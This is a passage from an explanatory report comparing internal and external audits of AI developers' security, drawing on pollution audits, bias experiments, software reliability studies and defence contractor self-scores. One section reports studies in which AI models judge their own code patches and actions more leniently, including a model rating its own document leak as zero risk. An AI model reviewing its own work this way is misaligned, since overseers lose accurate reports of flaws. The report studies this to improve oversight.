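Internal reviewers can also repeat their reviews more often. Gomez and colleagues describe unscheduled internal reviews that reach a limited conclusion within six to eight weeks, and automated checks that run continuously. A company could compare the accounts that can read its weights with an approved list every night, although someone would have to verify the software that does this. Repeated outside audits cost much more. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for the most basic outside audit they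 describe, and $1 million or more for the next level up.

If an internal review finds surplus accounts, for example, the head of security can order staff to close them that afternoon, while an outside auditor can only recommend it. But only reviewers with management authority have this advantage, and they are the least independent. An internal auditor who designed the fix would be reviewing their own work at the next audit.

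### The trade-off between access and secrecy

Gomez and colleagues sort the information a reviewer might need into four kinds. Structural information, such as organisation charts and policies, shows who is responsible for access to the weights. Procedural information describes how the safeguards are supposed to work. To find out whether they work, a reviewer needs operational information, such as interviews and incident records, and technical information, such as logs and system settings, but these two kinds are also the most useful to a thief.

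Internal auditors can read all of this on machines the company owns and monitors. Giving outsiders the same access adds people whom a thief could bribe or hack, and an auditor who works for several AI developers might carry secrets between them. Brundage and colleagues still favour deep access, but suggest giving auditors monitored company laptops, having them work on the premises, and dividing the work so that no auditor sees everything.

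Companies have tried some arrangements for outside evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people, examined the private reasoning of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, with limits on the length of its access and the amount it could request. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested secure hardware that protects the secrets of both the company and the evaluator. By January 2026 they had used it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

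The extra danger of giving auditors access depends partly on how many people already have it. Letting five auditors copy the weights increases the number of people who can by about 1% if 400 employees already can, but by half if only ten can. A company with careless permissions therefore has the weakest case for keeping auditors out to protect secrecy. Auditors can also check the permissions without being able to copy the weights. They need the account lists, settings and logs, which could help someone plan a theft but don't contain the model.

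### What an all-clear is worth

Both sides can be right, since one argument is mostly about whether reviewers report problems and the other is about whether they can find them. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo combined the two when she defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it (quoted in Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, *Measuring Audit Quality*).

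The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of having a serious flaw. An internal reviewer finds 80% of such flaws but reports only half of those, while an outsider finds 50% and reports 95% of those. Neither ever reports a flaw that isn't there. Out of 10,000 such systems, 3,000 would have a serious flaw.

| | Internal reviewer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 2,400 | 1,500 |
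| Flaws reported | 1,200 | 1,425 |
| Flawed systems given an all-clear | 1,800 | 1,575 |
| All systems given an all-clear | 8,800 | 8,575 |
| Chance of a flaw despite an all-clear | 20.5% | 18.4% |

The outsider finds 900 fewer flaws, but a system the outsider clears is slightly less likely to have one. More skill would help the internal reviewer surprisingly little. If he found every flaw but still reported only half of them, a system he cleared would have a 17.6% chance of being flawed. If he kept his present skill but reported his findings as candidly as the outsider does, that chance would fall to 9.3%.

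An internal reviewer who doesn't report a flaw he has found isn't necessarily being dishonest. He may notice that several hundred accounts can read the model weights and sincerely classify this as an acceptable risk, as NASA's engineers did with the damaged O-rings.

Suppose both reviewers examine every system and their misses are unrelated. The outsider reports 47.5% of the 1,800 flaws that the internal reviewer did not report, or 855, leaving 945. Both reviewers give an all-clear to those 945 flawed systems and the 7,000 sound ones, so the chance of a flaw after two all-clears is 945 out of 7,945, or 11.9%.

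But the outsider might report the same 1,200 flaws as the internal reviewer, plus 225 others. Both reviewers would then miss 1,575 flaws, and the chance of a flaw after both all-clears would be 18.4%, the same as after the outsider's alone. Two reviews could overlap this much if the outsider relied on the same logs and the same explanations from the access team. If the two reviewers instead reported completely different flaws, only 375 would remain and the chance would fall to 5.1%. A company that pays for a second review should therefore look for someone who will work from different evidence.

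The ranking of the two reviewers also depends on the invented numbers. If the internal reviewer reported 60% of the flaws he found instead of half, his all-clear would be slightly stronger evidence of security than the outsider's. A fairly small difference in candour can therefore change which reviewer deserves more trust, and a company would find that difference very hard to measure in its own staff.

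### Two positions on auditing AI developers

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues argued for internal audit at AI developers. They accept that outsiders may see it as "marking one's own homework", and that auditors hired from the technical teams may end up reviewing their own work. They think the best balance is a mixed arrangement in which the company employs a head of audit, who plans the work and brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material can stay with the internal auditors, or even with the head of audit alone.

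A month later, Brundage and colleagues argued for outside audits. They consider internal audit units alone "insufficiently independent to provide credible assurance", even when separate from the product teams. They worry about groupthink, and that companies under pressure to release models will push their safety staff to narrow a review or sign off early. They add that an auditor who works with several developers can compare them and notice weaknesses that each one has come to accept.

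The two papers draw different lessons from Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. Brundage and colleagues use it to show the danger of letting a manufacturer certify its own work under commercial pressure. Gomez and colleagues use it to show that auditors need to see whether staff follow the written procedures. The lessons are compatible, since a reviewer can fail by giving in to commercial pressure or by checking only the written procedures.

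Gomez and colleagues present internal audit as a complement to external evaluation, and Brundage and colleagues likewise say that outside audits complement a company's internal safety work rather than replace it. Both want reviewers to state less confidence when a company restricts access. Brundage and colleagues add that outside auditors should count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason.

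Both papers approve of METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. Gomez and colleagues treat it as an example to follow for combining internal and external work, while Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits to reach their lowest level of assurance. METR relied mostly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions, and inspected little of the sensitive evidence directly. This protected Anthropic's secrets, but METR could have repeated any mistake that Anthropic's staff sincerely believed.

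The main disagreement is about who should control the work of outside specialists. A head of audit with real protection from management could give a company's directors good reason to trust a finding. But if that person also chooses the specialists' questions and decides what they can see, the specialists are likely to miss many of the same things as the internal team. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to choose their own methods and be able to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. This is better for readers outside the company because it gives the outside review a better chance of catching what the internal one missed.

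## Experiments on reviewers with a stake in the result

A company can rarely measure how candid its reviewers are, because it would have to know about the flaws they found and didn't report. Pollution audits are easier to check, since anyone with the right equipment can visit a factory a few days after the auditor and measure its emissions again. Economists working in the Indian state of Gujarat took such repeat measurements to find out how auditors' reports changed when factories no longer chose and paid them.

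### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has made highly polluting factories hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the smoke and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. So many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

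In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new audit rules for two years and left the rest to hire auditors as before. The new rules made four changes.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
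4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' results.

The engineers also re-measured pollution at some of the plants under the old rules. The table shows how often each group's readings for particulates, the solid matter in smoke, fell just inside the legal limit.

| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineers' re-checks |
|---|---|---|
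| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Auditor assigned and paid from the fund | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, the auditors found only 7% of particulate readings over the limit, but the engineers found 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limits. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't end them. The auditors still reported far more readings just inside the limit than the engineers did.

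Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants where the new rules applied. Better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the result, because the same firms reported differently depending on their incentives.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings,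 the estimate dropped to 0.11.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes reduced false reports, because the plants got all of them together. Some would probably have failed alone. For example, a factory could still shop for a lenient auditor if a central fund paid the fee, and an auditor whom nobody re-checked could take the higher pay and keep inventing readings. The auditors' reported readings did jump at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, but this wasn't a randomised comparison. An AI company that only moved its auditors' fees into a central fund would have no good reason to expect an 80% fall in false reports.

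The Gujarat auditors were also outsiders under both sets of rules. The experiment therefore supports the worry about external reviewers whom a company picks and pays, but it didn't compare external reviewers with a company's own staff.

A company could plant a flaw in a system to see whether its reviewers report it, since nobody can re-measure a clean security review the way the engineers re-measured smoke. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which a supervisor changes something at random and watches whether the monitor reports the change.

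### Paying people to be impartial

Auditors who make up readings do so knowingly, so they can stop when the incentives change. If most bias is unconscious, as Moore and colleagues argued in 2006, a reward for accuracy should have less effect. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* tests this prediction in three experiments.

In the first experiment, Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The difference is modest, but the employer was imaginary and paid them nothing. The auditors also estimated the right figures. The company's auditors gave estimates more favourable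 to it, but the paper reports that this difference was not statistically significant.

As a possible remedy, the experiment also had some auditors produce their own figure before judging the company's, which should have made them harder to sway. It made no measurable difference. This is evidence against having a reviewer count the accounts before reading the access team's explanation, although five paper exercises are weak grounds for dropping such an easy precaution.

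For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 112 people in Pittsburgh through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. In each group of four, two people played the buyer and seller of a fictional company, and the other two played agents, one advising each side. After giving their advice, the agents privately told the experimenters what they really thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of eight professors. The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

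The agents knew their role had influenced them, but they underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their figure by about $130,000, but their figure was $4.2 million below the professors'.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with another 112 people and paid every agent a fixed fee, so that no agent gained from the client's success. The gap narrowed but didn't close, with averages of $16.5 million for sellers' agents and $11.3 million for buyers' agents. Whether the agents had chatted with their clients first or never met them made no significant difference. More than half the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' value, but only a quarter of all the agents were.

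The same researchers ran the repeat, so it is weaker support than a repeat by sceptics would be. Each experiment had only 56 agents, and $3 is a small reward. A security engineer has much stronger reasons to get the answer right, and part of her question has a definite answer. On this evidence, taking a side would be more likely to bias her judgement of whether several hundred accounts are too many than her count of the accounts.

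The Gujarat auditors reported very differently under new rules on pay and selection, but the Pittsburgh agents' private estimates didn't depend significantly on whether they earned a fixed fee, a share of the client's gains or a chance of future business. The results probably differ because the Gujarat experiment measured what people reported, while the private estimates measured what they believed. Pay did affect the advice that the Pittsburgh agents gave openly. Only 17% of those hoping for future business endorsed the client's valuation as it stood, compared with about half of the others. Two-thirds of the changes they suggested would have made the valuation more extreme in the client's favour.

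Better incentives can therefore stop reviewers from hiding what they know, but they may not restore the judgement of someone who has already taken a side. If the engineer's colleague has defended the access design in a meeting, a bonus for accuracy probably won't undo the effect on the colleague's judgement, so the managers would do better to pick another reviewer.

### Independent checkers in software projects

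Some software projects use "independent verification and validation", in which people who didn't write a program check whether it meets its specification and its users' needs. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* describes a controlled study of the method by James Arthur and colleagues, which NASA funded in the late 1990s. They set up two development groups and gave only one of them independent checkers, to see whether the checkers would help the group find faults earlier, fix them faster and produce a more robust program. Their verdict was favourable. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, later called working without independent checkers "a recipe for failure".

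NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory came to the opposite conclusion when it tried independent verification and validation on two medium-sized flight software projects. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* compares these projects with two similar past projects and finds that the checkers improved neither the process nor the product.

Neither study is strong. With so few projects on each side, one gifted programmer could affect the results more than the checkers. In the controlled study, the group with independent checkers also had more people, so the study can't show whether adding the same number of checkers from inside the group would have worked as well. Together, the two studies give reason to doubt claims that independent checkers always, or never, find more faults.

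### Separate people, shared mistakes

The best evidence on whether outsiders miss the same flaws as a system's builders comes from an experiment on programmers rather than reviewers. In the 1980s, some engineers proposed making critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running the versions together and taking a majority vote on each answer. This works best if the versions fail independently, meaning that a mistake in one does not help predict where the others will fail.

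In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss the project. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran it through a million more.

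Six of the programs never failed, and all but four gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 tests would have had such joint failures.

About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but can give different answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Other students forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Neither distance between the programmers nor experience prevented shared faults. They turned up at both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

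Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they had tested only one small problem, mostly with students who had less than a year of work experience, and they didn't conclude that voting between programs was useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

AI has made the experiment much cheaper to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, which write and edit software with little supervision. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many had made the same mistake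 of calculating the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them, which isn't always the same one.

Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures in the million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures and two better ones could outvote it. In a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used twelve models and 224 programming problems. Five programs voting together raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if they had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30%.

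Reviewing a system is different from writing one, but similar causes could make reviewers miss the same flaws. An outside firm may hire from the same courses as the access team, run the same scanning software and follow the same written standard. If the courses, software and standard all treat one kind of account as harmless, having no stake in the result won't help the firm spot the problem. The AI results suggest that a second opinion from a similar source is usually worth having, but much less valuable than it appears.

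### AI models that review their own work

Coding agents often review their own changes before a person accepts them. An AI model has no salary or reputation to protect, but it can still be lenient about its own work.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same work in two settings: in the conversation where the model had apparently produced it, and in a new conversation, as if a user had pasted it in. In the new conversation, the models rated a randomly chosen working code patch above a randomly chosen failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when models rated their own patches in the next turn of the conversation, and to 89% when they wrote and rated a patch in a single response.

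The models mainly became more lenient towards bad work when it appeared to be their own, and bad work is what a security reviewer most needs to catch. In one test with insecure code, a model was five times as likely to approve the patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. Large shifts towards harsher judgements were five to ten times rarer.

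Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, typically changing the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the work was in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Giving the model more time to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias, but moving the work to a new conversation largely removed it. That move takes seconds with a model but is impossible with the access team. The risk also arises in investigations, since METR has used a model involved in an incident to help analyse that incident.

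The bias was also much weaker when models rated code that another model had written. A company that tests its AI reviewer only on other people's code could therefore get an excellent result and still miss many problems in its own code. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in today's long coding sessions is uncertain.

Other researchers have instead asked whether a model prefers its own text to someone else's, and their results conflict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged answers to medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside models did. The bias appeared even when the researchers hid the authors' names, and it fell by about 8% when they revealed them.

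A model might also rate its own answer highly without being biased, because the answer may be better or the question may be so hard that the model would find any similar wrong answer convincing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test. It compares how often a model prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the difference as bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses the same problem by using other models' scores as the standard, and finds that a model's writing style and later training both affect how much it favours itself.

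*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) provides the clearest contrary result. It tested ten more recent models and found that apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for other differences. Before those controls, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to favour their own work by between 0.5 and 1.1 points, while Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored their own work lower than others' by 0.7 and 0.9 points. This doesn't overturn the result from Khullar and colleagues, who had models rate identical work in both settings, so differences in quality couldn't explain the gap.

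Using a second model from the same developer may not solve the problem either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models favoured others from their own family, including one study that adjusted for answer quality. Such a reviewer is a bit like the engineer's colleague on the next team, who didn't build the access system but learned to build things the same way.

### Builders and their own flaws

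These experiments give a company good reason to care about who chooses and pays its reviewers, and to re-check some of their work. They show much less about how a skilled security team behaves when the flaw is in its own work. The Gujarat auditors hadn't built the factories, and the Pittsburgh agents hadn't founded the company they valued. The AI models did judge their own work, but they weren't protecting careers or friendships.

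Knight and Leveson found a little evidence in the builders' favour when they asked students to estimate how reliable their own programs were. Twenty-one students gave figures between 75% and 100%. Most of the programs turned out to be more reliable than the students had estimated. So people don't always overrate what they have made, at least when they have nothing to lose by being modest. But being modest didn't help the students find the remaining faults.

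A direct test would need many security teams and systems with known flaws. Each team would review one system it had built and one that another team had built. Every system would get both kinds of review, so that a system that was hard to review couldn't distort the result. The researchers would have to record both what each team found and what it reported.

Such a test would be expensive, and its purpose would be hard to keep secret. The accounting firm's auditors had to sign a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias" before they read their five cases. They then rejected nearly three-quarters of the accounts, whereas auditors in real life approve the vast majority. A security team that knew researchers were watching might be just as strict with its own work during the test, then return to its usual habits.

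## Self-assessments compared with outside checks

Records from ordinary business avoid this problem because the people who made them weren't taking part in a study. The most useful records include an owner's score of its own security and a later score of the same thing by someone else. Such pairs are rare because few owners get a second score and fewer publish it. The clearest example comes from a military contractor required to file its own scores with the Defense Department.

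### MORSECORP's two scores

MORSECORP is a private company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts. In January 2021 it scored itself 104 on the Defense Department's scale of −203 to 110, which implied that at most six of the 110 requirements were unmet.

In May 2022 the company hired an outside consultant to look for gaps. That July, the consultant gave it a score of −142. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025), the consultant told the company that it had fully implemented only about 22% of the requirements.

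| Date | Score | Who produced it | Filed with the Defense Department? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 21, 2021 | 104 | MORSECORP | Yes |
| July 27, 2022 | −142 | Outside consultant | No |
| June 15, 2023 | 57 | Third party | Yes |
| October 2023 | 82 | Third party | Yes |
| May 2024 | 110 | Third party | Yes |

MORSECORP's score of 104 stayed on file for nearly 29 months, including almost 11 months after the company learned of the −142 score. Any official who looked the company up during that time would have found a nearly perfect score. MORSECORP did not replace it until three months after receiving a subpoena about its security, according to *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025).

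The two scores are 246 points apart, but they were given 18 months apart, and the settlement doesn't establish what an accurate score would have been in January 2021. Still, the company's security is unlikely to have collapsed in that time. MORSECORP admitted that it hadn't fully implemented the requirements at any time from January 2018 to February 2023, and that some of the gaps could have led to "significant exploitation of the network". It also admitted that it had no consolidated written plan for each of its systems until January 21, 2021, the day it filed the score of 104. Anyone scoring a system would normally start from such a plan, because it describes how each requirement is met.

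A score of −142 measures distance from a written standard. It doesn't mean that anyone could have broken into the network. Part of the shortfall was in paperwork. Of the 72 repair plans the consultant proposed, 28 dealt only with documents, and the other 44 included technical work.

The consultant's review helped MORSECORP, whose score rose by 199 points in less than a year, but it didn't help the Army or the Air Force, because the consultant reported to the company, which didn't share the result. An external review can therefore be skilled and candid and still leave outsiders misinformed. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first under the False Claims Act based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessor gave it a lower one.

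Kevin Berich had sued MORSECORP in January 2023, five months before the company corrected the record. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement* identifies him as its head of security. His complaint alleged that senior executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply. MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which Berich received $851,000. The company admitted the facts about its scores and safeguards, but in the settlement fraud remains the government's allegation.

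The settlement doesn't record who calculated the figure of 104, so it can't show whether the people who built the safeguards had fooled themselves. It does show that by July 2022 the company had the right information and didn't pass it on, which better detection wouldn't have fixed.

### A score for a system that didn't exist

In December 2020, Georgia Tech and its research company filed a score of 98 that supposedly covered the whole campus. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the government alleged that no campus-wide computer system existed and that the score described a "fictitious" environment. The government also alleged that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research for the military had failed to install, update or run antivirus software until December 2021.

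If that is right, somebody could have added up the 98 correctly. An outside reviewer who only checked the sums, or asked whether the safeguards on the form were good, would have missed the problem too. To find it, the reviewer would have had to ask which machines the form covered.

Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza brought the lawsuit against Georgia Tech in 2022. Both had been senior members of the university's cybersecurity compliance team, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, which filed its own complaint in August 2024. The case ended in September 2025 with a payment of $875,000, including $201,250 for the two men. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) says this was far less than people had expected. Georgia Tech had argued that the government had told it the research didn't need these restrictions.

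This case is weaker evidence than MORSECORP because nobody produced a second score and the settlement included no finding of liability. But in both cases, security staff disputed the score their own organisation had filed. That reflects well on internal reviewers, and it is a reason to be wary of scores their employer releases on their behalf.

### The scores nobody disputed

Both cases became public because an insider recognised a problem and was willing to sue. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) lists other ways such investigations begin, including hotline complaints, referrals from other agencies and reports of break-ins. All of them depend on something arousing suspicion, so accurate scores do not prompt lawsuits, and a false score can stay on file if no insider notices it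 or dares to complain.

Settlements therefore can't show how common false scores are. In the 2020 rule that introduced the scores (*Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*, 2020), the U.S. Department of Defense counted about 39,000 organisations a year receiving contracts with the relevant security clause. A handful of settlements is compatible with about 390 wildly inflated scores on file, if 1% of those organisations had posted them, or with nearly 8,000, if 20% had.

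The department estimated that calculating a score would take half an hour and cost $49.54, assuming the contractor already knew which requirements it hadn't met. MORSECORP's consultant took almost three months after being hired to produce a result. A contractor that doesn't know its own gaps can still calculate a score in half an hour that looks reliable but is useless.

### What government assessors found

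The Defense Department has its own team that assesses contractors. README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push* reports that in 2022 the team's director, John Ellis, said three-quarters of the 220 contractors it had assessed over the previous three years had failed to implement baseline controls and had to agree to fix them. PubKGroup's *DCMA Developing CMMC Early Adopter Program* reports the same result from a panel discussion, where Ellis said only 25% of assessed companies were compliant.

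Three-quarters is the share of contractors that fell short of the standard, including any that had reported this themselves, so it doesn't measure how many overrated themselves. A contractor that gave itself 60 and got 60 from the government would count as a failure even though its self-assessment was accurate. Neither report compares the government's results with the contractors' own scores, and contractors didn't have to post scores until late 2020, partway through the period. The department also focused its assessments on contractors on priority programmes, so the sample wasn't random.

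The DoD Office of Inspector General's audits have similar limits. The office published five between 2018 and 2023, covering 29 contractors. Four found contractors that didn't enforce strong passwords or multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, and four found contractors that were slow to find or fix known vulnerabilities. All these companies had agreed to meet the standard, so the audits are good evidence that some contractors' assurances were wrong. But three of the audits came out before the scoring rule took effect, and the auditors tested selected safeguards without recalculating any contractor's score. For the 2019 audit, the office also used a nonstatistical sample, so the results can't be generalised to all contractors.

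The audits reflect worse on the department. The inspector general consistently found that contracting officials had no process to verify that contractors met the requirements the auditors tested. As of October 2023, officials had not completed 24 of the resulting recommendations, some of which were four years old.

When the department introduced the scores, it planned to check about 310 contractors a year itself, which would cover roughly 2% of the 39,000 in three years. Some of its checks are also shallow. In Inside Defense's *Pentagon agency to conduct contractor compliance survey based on NIST standard*, an official described one planned survey of self-scored companies as a comparison of each company's paperwork with its score, and said his team wasn't "actually going out and verifying the implementation". A safeguard that existed only on paper would therefore pass. The survey was to include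 companies with a wide range of scores, which makes it a much fairer sample than the lawsuits.

A high score isn't suspicious in itself, because some contractors do well under closer inspection. DCMA, the department's contract management agency, gave the research organisation RAND 106 out of 110 in its most thorough kind of assessment.

### Contractors' doubts about their own scores

Many contractors give themselves low scores. A survey of 302 contractors in May 2026 found an average self-reported score of 51, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). The average was 33 in 2025, when it was above zero for the first time in the survey's history. Companies trying to deceive the government would probably not have reported negative scores for years. MORSECORP's 104 was unusually high compared with these averages, and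 an official who knew them might have asked about it.

Contractors became less confident in their scores as the scores rose. The share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells help with these requirements and benefits if contractors feel unsure of themselves. Even so, contractors may have checked their scores more carefully because, when the survey took place, many expected to need certification by an outside firm from that November. If so, the prospect of an outside check can improve a self-assessment.

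The certification requirement might have produced thousands of paired scores over the next few years, but the department suspended it in July 2026, before it took effect, and kept the self-assessments, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. The department said compliance costs were driving innovative companies away. Those costs are real. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the department's estimates for an assessment had run as high as $117,768. But the suspension also means that most self-scores will go unchecked for longer.

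### When the outside assessor is wrong

The comparisons so far treat the outside score as correct, but outside assessors also make mistakes. They may have a financial interest in the result too, since a consultant who hopes to sell repairs gains by finding faults and a firm that sells certificates gains by passing its clients. A gap between the internal and outside scores therefore usually shows only that the two assessors disagreed. MORSECORP is a stronger case, because nothing in the settlement suggests that its consultant exaggerated, and the company's admissions support the consultant's general findings.

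The Defense Department's inspector general reviewed 11 of the private firms authorised to certify contractors and found that the department hadn't effectively made sure that firms met every requirement before authorising them (Reuters, *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks*, 2026). The audit concerned the firms' eligibility, so it isn't evidence that they had certified insecure companies. GAO was also concerned that there might be too few firms to meet demand. The department could then waive certification for some contractors, which would leave their self-assessments unverified.

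Finding out which of two assessors is right requires a third measurement that depends on neither. For example, an expert team could attack the network, or a researcher could plant known flaws before the assessments. None of the audits and surveys described here included such a measurement.

### Federal agencies and their inspectors general

Federal agencies seem to offer a better comparison, because their chief information officers report on security to the White House every year and their inspectors general rate the same programmes. GAO reported in 2022 that inspectors general had judged only seven of 23 large civilian agencies to have effective programmes for fiscal year 2020. The agencies' own figures for the period showed progress on targets such as detecting intrusions and controlling who can log in.

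Both accounts could be accurate. An agency can install the required login system on nearly every computer and still have a security programme that its inspector general finds patchy, because the two assessments ask different questions. The gap is consistent with owners reporting what they have installed while inspectors look at how well it works, but it can't be used to measure how much owners inflate their marks.

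Some of the Defense Department's own systems hold the same kind of information as its contractors do, and the offices that own these systems must categorise them as at least moderate for confidentiality. By January 2022 the department's central information office had found that the owners had rated 13% of them too low, according to Industrial Cyber's *US GAO reports that DOD has partially implemented selected cybersecurity requirements*. The Air Force had wrongly categorised more than 20% of its systems, and the Defense Health Agency fewer than 10%.

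An owner who rates a system too low may also exempt it from an independent assessment, which NIST doesn't require for low-impact systems. The figure doesn't prove that owners did this deliberately, and the wide difference between the Air Force and the Defense Health Agency suggests that management or training was a major cause of the errors. The department's own central office reported the errors. Its reviewers were internal, but they hadn't rated the systems themselves.

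### Whether it helps to tell the employer

Berich, Craig and Koza all took their complaints to court. Most employees with a security concern never do, so whether an internal report does any good matters in more cases.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, 2020), the largest study of internal hotlines, analysed more than a million reports from a company that runs hotlines for other businesses. Companies whose staff used the hotline more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. An increase of one standard deviation in use, roughly the difference between a company with average use and one with fairly high use, was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% less in settlements over three years.

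A busy hotline can thus be a good sign, since every company has problems and an unused hotline may only mean that staff don't trust it. But hotlines weren't assigned at random in the study. Good managers may both encourage complaints and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, in which case other companies wouldn't get the same results by copying their hotlines. Fewer lawsuits could also mean that a company learned of its problems early enough to prepare a defence, though the simpler explanation is that it fixed some of them.

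In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud that had come to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. The employees weren't paid to look for fraud. Of those whose names became public, 82% said that after reporting the fraud they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

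Money seems to have encouraged employees to report fraud. In health care, where whistleblowers can often sue under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, but sums like Berich's $851,000, which came from the same law, probably affect who comes forward.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly asks its members about frauds they have investigated. Its 2024 report covers 1,921 cases. Tips uncovered 43% of them, internal audit 14% and external audit 3%, and just over half of the tips came from employees. External audit found the smallest share of the three, but most external auditors are hired to give an opinion on the accounts and visit for a few weeks a year. The figures also exclude undiscovered frauds, which different methods may be better at finding.

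All three studies are about fraud and misconduct, and security flaws differ in ways that affect how far the results apply. Fraud has a culprit, and colleagues may notice false invoices or unexplained money and usually know that what they are seeing is wrong. A badly set permission may look like any other permission, and the person who set it may have meant well. For example, if several hundred people can copy a company's model weights, most of them have probably never wondered whether they should have that access.

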